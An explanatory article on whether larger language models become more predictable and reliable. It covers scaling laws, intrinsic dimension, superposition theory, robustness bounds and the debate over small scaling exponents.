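# Do larger language models become more or less predictable and reliable?

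## What grows when a language model grows, and what reliability means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Its developers start with billions of random numbers and adjust them until the program predicts a huge body of writing well. After further training, the same program can serve as a chatbot, write code or work as an agent on longer tasks.

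Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means increasing the number of adjustable values, the amount of training text or the computation used in training. Larger models predict text better, but that does not settle whether people can foresee what a larger model will do or rely on it more. People disagree about this partly because they use terms imprecisely. "Size" can refer to several quantities that grow at different rates or do not grow at all, and a model can become more reliable in one sense but less reliable in another.

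### From text to a prediction

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, four to five characters long on average in English. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer first mixes some information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary against the last token's vector and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write, the program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can produce different answers.

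Training needs a measure of how good the model's predictions are, called the loss. It is the average of −log p over many tokens of real text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, point out that predicting the next token is essentially the guessing game that Claude Shannon played with human subjects to estimate the information content of written English. The loss is also a code length, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a compressor using that model needs to store it.

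A language model's loss is an average over all the tokens it predicts, so a comma counts as much as the date of a treaty. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal without becoming any more truthful.

The loss cannot reach zero when the preceding text allows more than one next word. After "she ordered a cup of", for example, both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as an exact sum of two parts. The first is H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the next token Y that remains even for a perfect predictor that sees the context X. The second is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Scaling can shrink this gap but does not change H(Y|X), the irreducible loss.

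### What "dimension" can mean

A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, N, the adjustable numbers mentioned above. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an approximation for a standard transformer, N ≈ 12 × depth × width², where depth is the number of layers. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the depth doubles N, while doubling the width quadruples it. At a fixed N, the balance between depth and width has little effect on the loss. In the paper's tests, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of the 48-layer model.

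A context of 1,024 tokens, each with a vector of 1,600 numbers, is a point in a space of about 1.6 million dimensions, but real text occupies very little of that space. The intrinsic dimension of the data, d, is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where the points lie. For example, a wire bent through a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the wire fixes any position on it.

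For language models d seems to be small, and it does not grow with the width. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, fed 17-word sentences to models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They estimated d from the distances between each internal vector and its two nearest neighbours, and found it was on the order of ten at every width. But the number of straight-line directions needed to capture 99 percent of the variation grew in proportion to the width and ran into the thousands. So a wider model spreads the same few degrees of freedom over more axes. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range for d, 5 to 38, in models between 768 and 4,096 wide. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found about 8 for scientific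 prose and 10.5 for creative and opinion writing.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) gives reason to be cautious about the exact figures. In an ordinary sample, nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed once the samples held equally many distinct words. The estimates also change with the number of neighbours the method considers. It is safe to conclude from this work that the intrinsic dimension is far below the width, but much less safe to rely on a difference such as 8 against 10.5.

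### Why data thin out

Dividing each axis of a space into 10 intervals gives 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two, and 10^d in d dimensions. A million examples spread evenly would put 10,000 in each cell in two dimensions and one in each cell in six. In ten dimensions, only one cell in 10,000 would contain an example, so a model that has to guess the output for a new point will usually have no example nearby. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this the curse of dimensionality.

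The curse of dimensionality depends on where the data lie. If the million examples lie along a fairly straight line through the ten-dimensional grid, they fall into a few dozen cells, with plenty of examples in each. The data's intrinsic dimension therefore matters more than the nominal one, and making a model wider does not by itself make its data sparser.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) uses this picture to predict how loss falls as a model grows. Suppose a model uses its N parameters to cut the d-dimensional region where the data lie into N cells of side s, so that N = s^−d. If it fits a flat surface inside each cell, its error there shrinks as s², and the loss, which behaves like a squared error, shrinks as s⁴. Substituting for s gives a reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d), so the scaling exponent, which measures how fast loss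 falls as a resource grows, is about 4/d. Halving the side of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is about a thousand times for d = 10 and about 10^30 times for d = 100.

The rule held well when small networks learned to imitate other networks whose d the experimenters controlled, and reasonably well for image classifiers. For language it held only as an inequality: the exponent measured at the time implied a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponents to intrinsic dimension. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious smooth surface to divide into cells. They trained small transformers on random walks over a random graph, and the loss fell as a power law even though the data had no power law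 built in. Dividing a surface into cells is therefore one possible mechanism for regular scaling, but regular scaling does not prove that a model uses it.

### Two formulas for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that, when data and computation were plentiful, the loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N leaves out the embedding parameters, those that store the tokens' initial vectors. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The corresponding exponents were 0.095 for the number of training tokens and 0.050 for computation. The formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve had to flatten somewhere before zero.

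Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. From more than 400 models they fitted what people now call the Chinchilla formula, after the model that they built with its help:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

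The published values were wrong enough to matter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula.

| Symbol | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at typical sizes. The rest came from a fitting program that stopped too early. The original values implied that the best use of a budget was about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected values imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla based on their other two methods.

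The corrected formula shows why size alone is a poor guide to performance. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a parameter penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13, for a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla took the same amount of computation to train, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Its penalties are both 0.08, for a predicted loss of 1.97. It also scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

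The two formulas divide additional computation differently between model size and data. For ten times the computation, the 2020 formula calls for a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing both in equal proportion. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference to the earlier study's use of small models and its exclusion of embedding parameters from model size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) closed the gap by counting the last layer's computation, correcting the warm-up phase of training and tuning the optimiser. These explanations overlap, and all of them attribute the difference to the studies' methods rather than to language itself.

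Much the same is true of the jump in the parameter exponent from 0.076 to 0.35. In a test on six models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor E nearly halved the exponent. An exponent near 0.35 would also put Sharma and Kaplan's d at about 12, close to the later direct measurements. This match may be luck, because those measurements vary with the choice of text. Researchers disagree about what small exponents imply for cost.

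The smooth decline in loss as language models grow is well established, but a single curve extended far beyond the data deserves much less trust. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well but forecasts worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the target widens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative fits to four published sets of training runs that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When these fits were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

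E, the irreducible loss, is the hardest value to estimate because nobody has observed a perfect model. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a different formula to programs and gets a floor near zero. Scheibner and colleagues found that the surprise per character of web text kept falling as the model was given more context, with no plateau up to about 10,000 characters, while poems did seem to level off. The loss is therefore irreducible only relative to the context available to the model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base, the best model in its comparison, had a loss of 0.638. If that floor is close to correct, about 7 percent of Kimi-K2-Base's loss on that text could still be removed.

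### Predictable in what sense, reliable in what sense

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety, from a single query up to the future of the whole field. Three kinds matter for scaling: predicting a model's loss, as in the curves above; predicting which tasks the next model will manage; and predicting whether a particular answer will be right. Abilities are harder to forecast than loss because some seem to appear abruptly with size. Success at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at another, just as an insurer can forecast next year's deaths among a million clients quite well without knowing whether a particular client will die.

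The same work illustrates the point with six self-driving cars that all have the same average score, 62.5 percent. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger can decide beforehand when to use it. Another fails in no pattern that anyone can find, which makes it hard to use safely.

Reliability also has four parts. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question, and a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are right. The fourth part is abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer. Researchers usually measure this by the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided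 by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

These can move in opposite directions. For example, two hypothetical models might each be asked 100 questions and state 83 percent confidence in every answer they give.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong | 10 | 24 |
| Declined | 40 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 80% |
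| Right when it answers | 83% | 74% |

The larger model is more capable, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers. Its stated confidence is too high, while the smaller model's is accurate. The larger model is the better choice for someone who can check every answer, but someone who must act on the answers without checking them may well prefer the smaller one.

There are three main views on how scaling affects predictability and reliability. The first is that growth brings regular gains. Liu supports this in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* with a theory of superposition, in which models represent more features than they have dimensions and part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Critics reply that growth cannot make models reliable, because the gains shrink as costs rise, activity inside the models becomes sparser and less stable, and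 the remaining errors are harder to predict. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that the task limits reliability, since no model of any size can recover information that its input leaves undetermined.

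## The case that larger models improve in a regular way

A curve that fits past models well may not hold for larger ones, so people who expect models to keep improving with size look for a cause that would still operate in models larger than any yet built. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that larger models improve because their representations interfere less with one another. The interference arises because a language model has to represent many more things than it has dimensions, and a wider model reduces it by giving the representations more room.

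### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "someone has mentioned a dog". In the usual picture, each feature has its own direction in the model's internal space, and the internal vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than m features as directions in that space, some of those directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. Superposition causes interference: when the model reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

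Superposition causes more error when many features are active at once than when few are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three features are represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers all three features exactly from two coordinates. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as for an input with no features.

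Liu and colleagues studied this trade-off in a toy model adapted from one by the AI company Anthropic. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 2. The toy model compresses the list into m numbers, h, and tries to rebuild it as y:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The offsets b are usually slightly negative, which removes small false readings but also weakens the true ones. The loss is the squared distance between y and x. The model has no transformer layers, so any loss comes from representation alone.

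Most runs had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and the largest had 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions. The experimenters controlled the amount of superposition with a training setting that either shrank the rows of W towards zero or pulled them towards length 1.

With weak superposition, the toy model gives roughly the m most frequent features their own perpendicular directions and drops the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If p_i, the frequency of the i-th most frequent feature, is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). In this regime, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies in the data do.

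With strong superposition, every feature gets a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps between these directions. In experiments, the loss fell as a power of m whether feature frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law or in a straight line, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 respectively. The theory's main attraction is that nearly the same law held for three very different kinds of data.

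### Why the loss falls as one over the width

Suppose only feature j is active, with strength v. The reading for another feature i should be zero, but before any correction it is v times the overlap of the two features' directions. The squared error is therefore proportional to the squared overlap.

The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1, and all have the same average by symmetry, so each averages 1/m.

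Training might arrange the directions better than chance, but there is a limit to how much it can gain. Take ν directions of length 1 and write all their overlaps in a ν-by-ν table, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table add up to ν, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal. That minimum is ν²/m. Subtracting the ν ones on the diagonal and dividing by the other ν(ν − 1) entries gives a mean squared overlap of at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of this mean, so

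largest overlap ≥ √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)))

When ν is much larger than m, the right-hand side is close to 1/√m. Here are the numbers for 50,000 directions, about one for each token in a typical vocabulary.

| | Width 1,000 | Width 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the largest overlap | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| Square of that bound | 0.00098 | 0.00023 |
| Mean squared overlap of random directions | 0.00100 | 0.00025 |

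Quadrupling the width halves the overlap and cuts its square to about a quarter. The best possible arrangement is barely better than a random one, which helps explain why the law depends so little on the details of the data.

Language models are trained on −log p rather than squared error, but Liu and colleagues argue that this does not change the exponent. When overlaps are small, −log p can be expanded in powers of them. The first-order terms mostly cancel, and the remainder depends on which words can replace one another in text, not on the model's width. The largest term that depends on width is again the squared overlap. This argument is heuristic and not a proof, since they did not solve the toy model and assumed that the directions spread out evenly because they saw this happen in training.

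### The test on real models

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues used four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as one feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Every token had a nonzero vector, and tokens far outnumbered dimensions, so by this measure the models were in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, with considerable scatter.

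They then measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted it with C/m^a plus a constant. They used the same C and a for all the models, but a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, a little below the predicted 1.

The wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the exponent in this test may partly reflect depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the effects of width and depth using about 200 data points from the Chinchilla experiments. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. They explain the depth exponent as the result of averaging across layers. If many layers make similar corrections with independent errors, the squared error of the combined result falls in inverse proportion to the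 number of layers. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the vectors of 99.6 percent of tokens by small and similar amounts. Averaging is a robust but inefficient way to use depth. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this explanation leaves open why the layers are so similar.

There is good evidence for the width law's exponent but less for the mechanism behind it. As Shi and colleagues note, the test measures overlaps only in the final matrix and uses tokens as stand-ins for the model's actual features. It does not measure interference in the middle layers, where most of the computation happens.

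In a rival account, the data matter much more. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analyse a model that predicts each word from the previous one through a bottleneck of adjustable width. The gain from width depends on α, the exponent of the word frequencies. If α is below 1, the error due to the bottleneck hardly falls until the width is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary. They measured α at about 0.94 in two collections of English text, and their predicted curves matched experiments on both. However, their model reads its features out linearly, and superposition helps only when something nonlinear, such as a ReLU, can filter out the interference. Both accounts may therefore be right about their own models. For transformers the question is empirical, and the exponents near 1 favour superposition.

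### From width to parameters

The law for width is compatible with the usual law for parameters, though it looks much steeper. The parameter count N is proportional to m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the depth. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as m³, so 1/m shrinks as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.35 in the corrected Chinchilla formula.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, show that growing the two in proportion is also the best policy. They write the loss of a fully trained model as

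L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where L₀ is the irreducible loss. For a fixed N, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Their fit to the Chinchilla models puts this ratio at about 64. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the removable part of the loss by less than 5 percent, which agrees with the earlier finding that a model's shape matters little.

Training adds another term to the loss, which falls as the number of training tokens to the power −1/3. When computation is split optimally between model size and data, the removable loss falls as computation to the power −1/6. Halving it therefore takes eight times the parameters and eight times the data, which requires 64 times the computation. Critics reply that this gain is small compared with the irreducible loss.

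Liu and Gore go further and argue that general properties of language models, such as superposition and the way scores become probabilities, fix the exponents, so that better data or a better design would change only the coefficients. If they are right, a developer could measure the coefficients on small models and forecast the loss of large ones more confidently than by fitting the exponents too. Their own checks don't settle the question, because they mostly fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. The Pythia models also cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the effects of width and depth well. In another family, Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects.

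### Where the law should stop

The theory implies that the 1/m relationship should stop holding once the width reaches the number of features. Interference then disappears, and the loss due to width should fall faster than 1/m and vanish. If tokens were the only features, this would happen at a width equal to the vocabulary size. The real number of features may be far larger, and Liu concedes that it is unknown. Liu concludes from these mechanisms that the removable parts of the loss will not level off above zero at any finite scale.

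The exponent also changes when a few features are much more common than the rest. In the toy model, it stayed near 1 until α reached about 1.5, then rose roughly as 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues found α close to 1 for tokens in ordinary text, so they do not expect loss to fall faster than 1/m for natural language, though it might for specialised tasks with very uneven features.

The law also fails when a model is too narrow. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that below a critical width the toy model leaves some features out entirely, even when all are equally common, and its loss hardly depends on width. Above that width, it represents every feature and the loss falls as 1/m. The critical width is proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this expression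 is about 265. Above the critical width, the loss also grows roughly as the square of k. Interference should therefore raise the loss much more on inputs that involve many features at once than on simple ones, and an average over all text would hide the difference.

### Smooth fits need more parameters

The 1/m law concerns average error. A theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives another reason to want large models, based on how sharply a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. This sensitivity is measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. When the constant is low, no small change to the input can change the output much.

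Fitting n data points generally takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the dimension of the inputs. More generally, if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise allows for, then, up to logarithmic factors and a term for how closely it fits,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

With a million examples in 100 dimensions, a model with a million parameters must have a constant of around 10 or more. Bringing the bound down to 1 takes 100 million parameters.

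The proof works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are random, either +1 or −1. In many high-dimensional spaces, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match both kinds of label. The chance that a particular function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can express roughly e^p distinct functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

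The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the technical name for the property that smooth functions are nearly constant almost everywhere. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both have it. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, although a mixture need not have the property itself.
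- The labels contain noise, and the model's training error is below the noise level, so it has memorised some of the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the bound with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gave a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy on deliberately altered images jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. They call this comparison highly speculative, but their estimate comes much closer to these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

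The theorem is only a loose analogy for language models, mainly because they don't usually meet its last assumption, that the model fits its training data below the noise level. Developers usually train them on far more tokens than parameters, about 20 per parameter in the Chinchilla recipe, and the loss stays above the irreducible level, so the bound does not apply. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level would avoid their conclusion. Text is also made of discrete tokens, and nobody has shown that it satisfies isoperimetry.

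*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the theorem to models with many outputs and, separately, to inputs that depend on one another. Both changes bring it closer to language. But the version for dependent inputs requires each label to depend only on the current input, even once the whole sequence is known. Text doesn't meet this condition, because the next token is the label for one prediction and part of the input for the following one, so the sequence reveals the label. Peter also notes that without isoperimetry the known bound loses its factor of d, and that some kinds of model stay fragile at any size. Even where the theorem holds, it shows that size is necessary for smoothness but not that it is sufficient.

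### What a lower loss leaves open

Even if loss falls regularly as models grow, it doesn't follow that larger models are more reliable. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token passage states a fact. A new model might improve by 0.02 nats on each of the other 999 tokens while its probability for the correct fact drops from 50% to 1%. Its average loss would still fall by about 0.016 nats. Liu accepts that low loss is necessary for good performance but may not be sufficient. Two models with the same loss could also have different strengths, with a wider model perhaps better at knowledge and a deeper one at reasoning.

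A perfect predictor of text can still give inconsistent or wrong answers. If 70 percent of the documents that answer a question give the right date and 30 percent give the same wrong one, a model with no removable loss will reproduce that split. If it samples its answers from that distribution, it will be wrong 30 percent of the time, and two answers to the same question will agree only 58 percent of the time.

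Calibration is more closely connected to loss, but a low loss guarantees only a weak form of it. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a model whose loss is g nats above the minimum assigns probabilities to next-token events that are off by at most √(g/2) on average. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla 0.16 nats above the minimum, which allows an average error of up to 28 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points would require a gap 32 times smaller, 0.005 nats. Under the one-sixth law, that would take about a billion times the computation. Real models may be much better calibrated than this worst case, but researchers have to measure that directly. The guarantee also covers only how likely a piece of text is to come next, and likely text can be false.

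Superposition may also create weaknesses that don't show up in the average. At a width of 1,000, a typical overlap of 0.03 between two features is harmless by itself. But an attacker who changes 1,000 features slightly, choosing each change so that its interference has the same sign, can shift the reading of another feature by about 30 times the size of each change. Shi and colleagues describe a toy-model experiment in which vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. In another experiment, on small classifiers, attacks stopped working once the width equalled the number of classes. These results establish the mechanism in small models, but it is still unclear whether it accounts for much of the fragility of large ones.

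Overlapping directions also make a model harder to inspect. Researchers usually don't know the features in advance and have to infer them from the model's activity. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent that activity as a short list of active features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Greater width reduces the overlap between any two directions, but if a larger model also represents more features, there are more of them to separate. Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, but acknowledge that this may make models harder to interpret and to keep safe.

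## The case that scaling cannot make models reliable

A loss that falls steadily may still fall too slowly to be useful. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that this is true of language models, and that making them reliable enough for science is intractable. Both work on computer simulation, where researchers judge a method by how fast its error shrinks as they use more computation.

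The argument starts from the small scaling exponents, which mean that every gain in accuracy requires a very large increase in data or computing power, and offers two possible explanations for them. The first is that the nonlinear steps that let a model learn may also give its outputs fat tails, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than under a bell curve. That kind of uncertainty shrinks slowly. The second is that larger datasets contain more accidental correlations, which are believed to overwhelm the genuine ones. On this view, errors could accumulate until extra data makes models worse. Even if both explanations are wrong, the argument could still be right about how much scaling each gain requires.

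### The price of a small exponent

If a method's error is proportional to 1/N^α, dividing the error by k takes k^(1/α) times as much of the resource N. Coveney and Succi use α = 0.1 as an optimistic exponent for language models, since Kaplan and colleagues had measured values from 0.05 to 0.095. They compare it with the exponents of two standard simulation methods. Grid methods divide space into cells and compute a value for each, while Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by averaging random samples.

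| Method | Exponent | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grid method, one dimension | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, optimistic case | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Language model, computation only | 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Scientists already consider Monte Carlo slow and put up with it because they have no alternative for some problems. Coveney and Succi add that, with an exponent of 0.1, doubling the data every year would double the information only every ten years.

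The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the older methods look better than they are. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) explain in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that a grid method's exponent is 2/D in D dimensions, so it is 2 only in one dimension. In 100 dimensions it is 0.02, and cutting the error tenfold would take 10⁵⁰ times as many cells. Monte Carlo keeps its exponent of 0.5 in any number of dimensions, but it estimates a single average, whereas a language model has to learn a different set of probabilities for every context. Neither method would do a language model's job with less computation. Succi and colleagues liken language models to a grid that places its cells only where the data lie, and call this ability remarkable.

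Still, a gain can be expensive even if no other method offers it for less. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes the cost argument without comparing scaling to simulation. Better algorithms may make training about three times cheaper in a year, but they lower the constant in the scaling law without changing its exponent. That description is fair, although constants can matter a good deal. If costs kept falling threefold every year, it would take a little over six years to offset a 1,024-fold increase and about 21 years to offset a 10-billion-fold increase.

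The low exponents also come from a study whose methods are in dispute, partly because of the problems described earlier. Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI at the time, now blames a bug in the original work, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. More importantly, the 2020 formula has no floor for the loss.

### Whether the irreducible loss is an error

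In the Chinchilla formula, the loss falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks with an exponent of about 1/3. Liu and colleagues account for that exponent with their 1/m law. Succi and colleagues report that critics of the 2025 paper often made the related objection that a loss isn't a numerical error, because developers don't necessarily try to drive it to zero.

They reply that a sound numerical method must be consistent, meaning its error vanishes as resources grow without limit. By that standard, a floor under the loss looks like a sign that something is wrong with the method.

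But the irreducible loss comes from uncertainty in the text, not from a mistake by the model. Correctly giving heads a probability of one half on every toss of a fair coin still produces a loss of 0.69 nats per toss. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, too, only the reducible part of the loss shrinks towards zero. A language model could therefore be perfectly consistent and still have a loss well above zero.

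Succi and colleagues' second reply doesn't depend on consistency. They argue that even with a floor, the total loss falls very slowly. They measure this with a running exponent, roughly the percentage by which the loss falls when N grows by 1 percent. For a loss of the form E + A/N^α, it equals α multiplied by the removable share of the loss. For models with unlimited training data, the corrected Chinchilla constants give these values:

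| Parameters | Removable share of the loss | Running exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | about 50% | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | 16% | 0.06 |
| 70 billion | 4% | 0.014 |
| 1 trillion | 2% | 0.006 |

Succi and colleagues are right about this. The floor makes up most of the loss in any model above about 9 million parameters, and for large models the running exponent is well below even 0.05. The 2020 figure of 0.076 may reflect the range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues trained, since the running exponent in the table passes through that value at roughly 330 million parameters, well inside their range.

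A small running exponent can't show by itself that a model is unreliable, because it can mean either that progress is hopelessly slow or that little error is left to remove. The exponent falls because the model is getting better, and for a perfect model it would be zero.

Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats, of which about 0.16 is removable. Halving the removable part would take about seven times the parameters and nearly seven times the text, or roughly 50 times the computation. The total loss would fall by 4 percent, to about 1.9. Succi and colleagues would see a 4 percent improvement for 50 times the computation, while their critics would say that half of the model's avoidable error had gone. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second is limited to error that a developer could have reduced.

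Halving the total loss, by contrast, would mean lowering it to 0.99, far below the floor of 1.82. If the formula is right, no model can do that, so the factor of 1,024 describes an impossible reduction. Cutting the removable loss tenfold would take roughly 400,000 times the computation, which is a vast increase but far less than a factor of 10²⁰. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for training to a third each year, they would offset the increase needed to halve the removable loss in under four years, and the increase needed to cut it tenfold in about twelve.

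The critics' position also has a weak point, since the floor, E, is an extrapolation. If its true value is lower than 1.82, some of what the formula treats as irreducible is ordinary error, and that error may shrink more slowly than an exponent of 1/3 suggests. More computation can reduce only the model's error, but people who rely on a model may care little whether a wrong answer came from that error or from real uncertainty in the text.

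### What the dimension of the data implies

Succi and colleagues argue that exponents should be small, citing Sharma and Kaplan's rule that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. They put d at about 100 for language, which gives an exponent of about 0.04. The exponent falls below 0.1 when d is above 40, and they conclude that any such dataset is "doomed to unsustainability".

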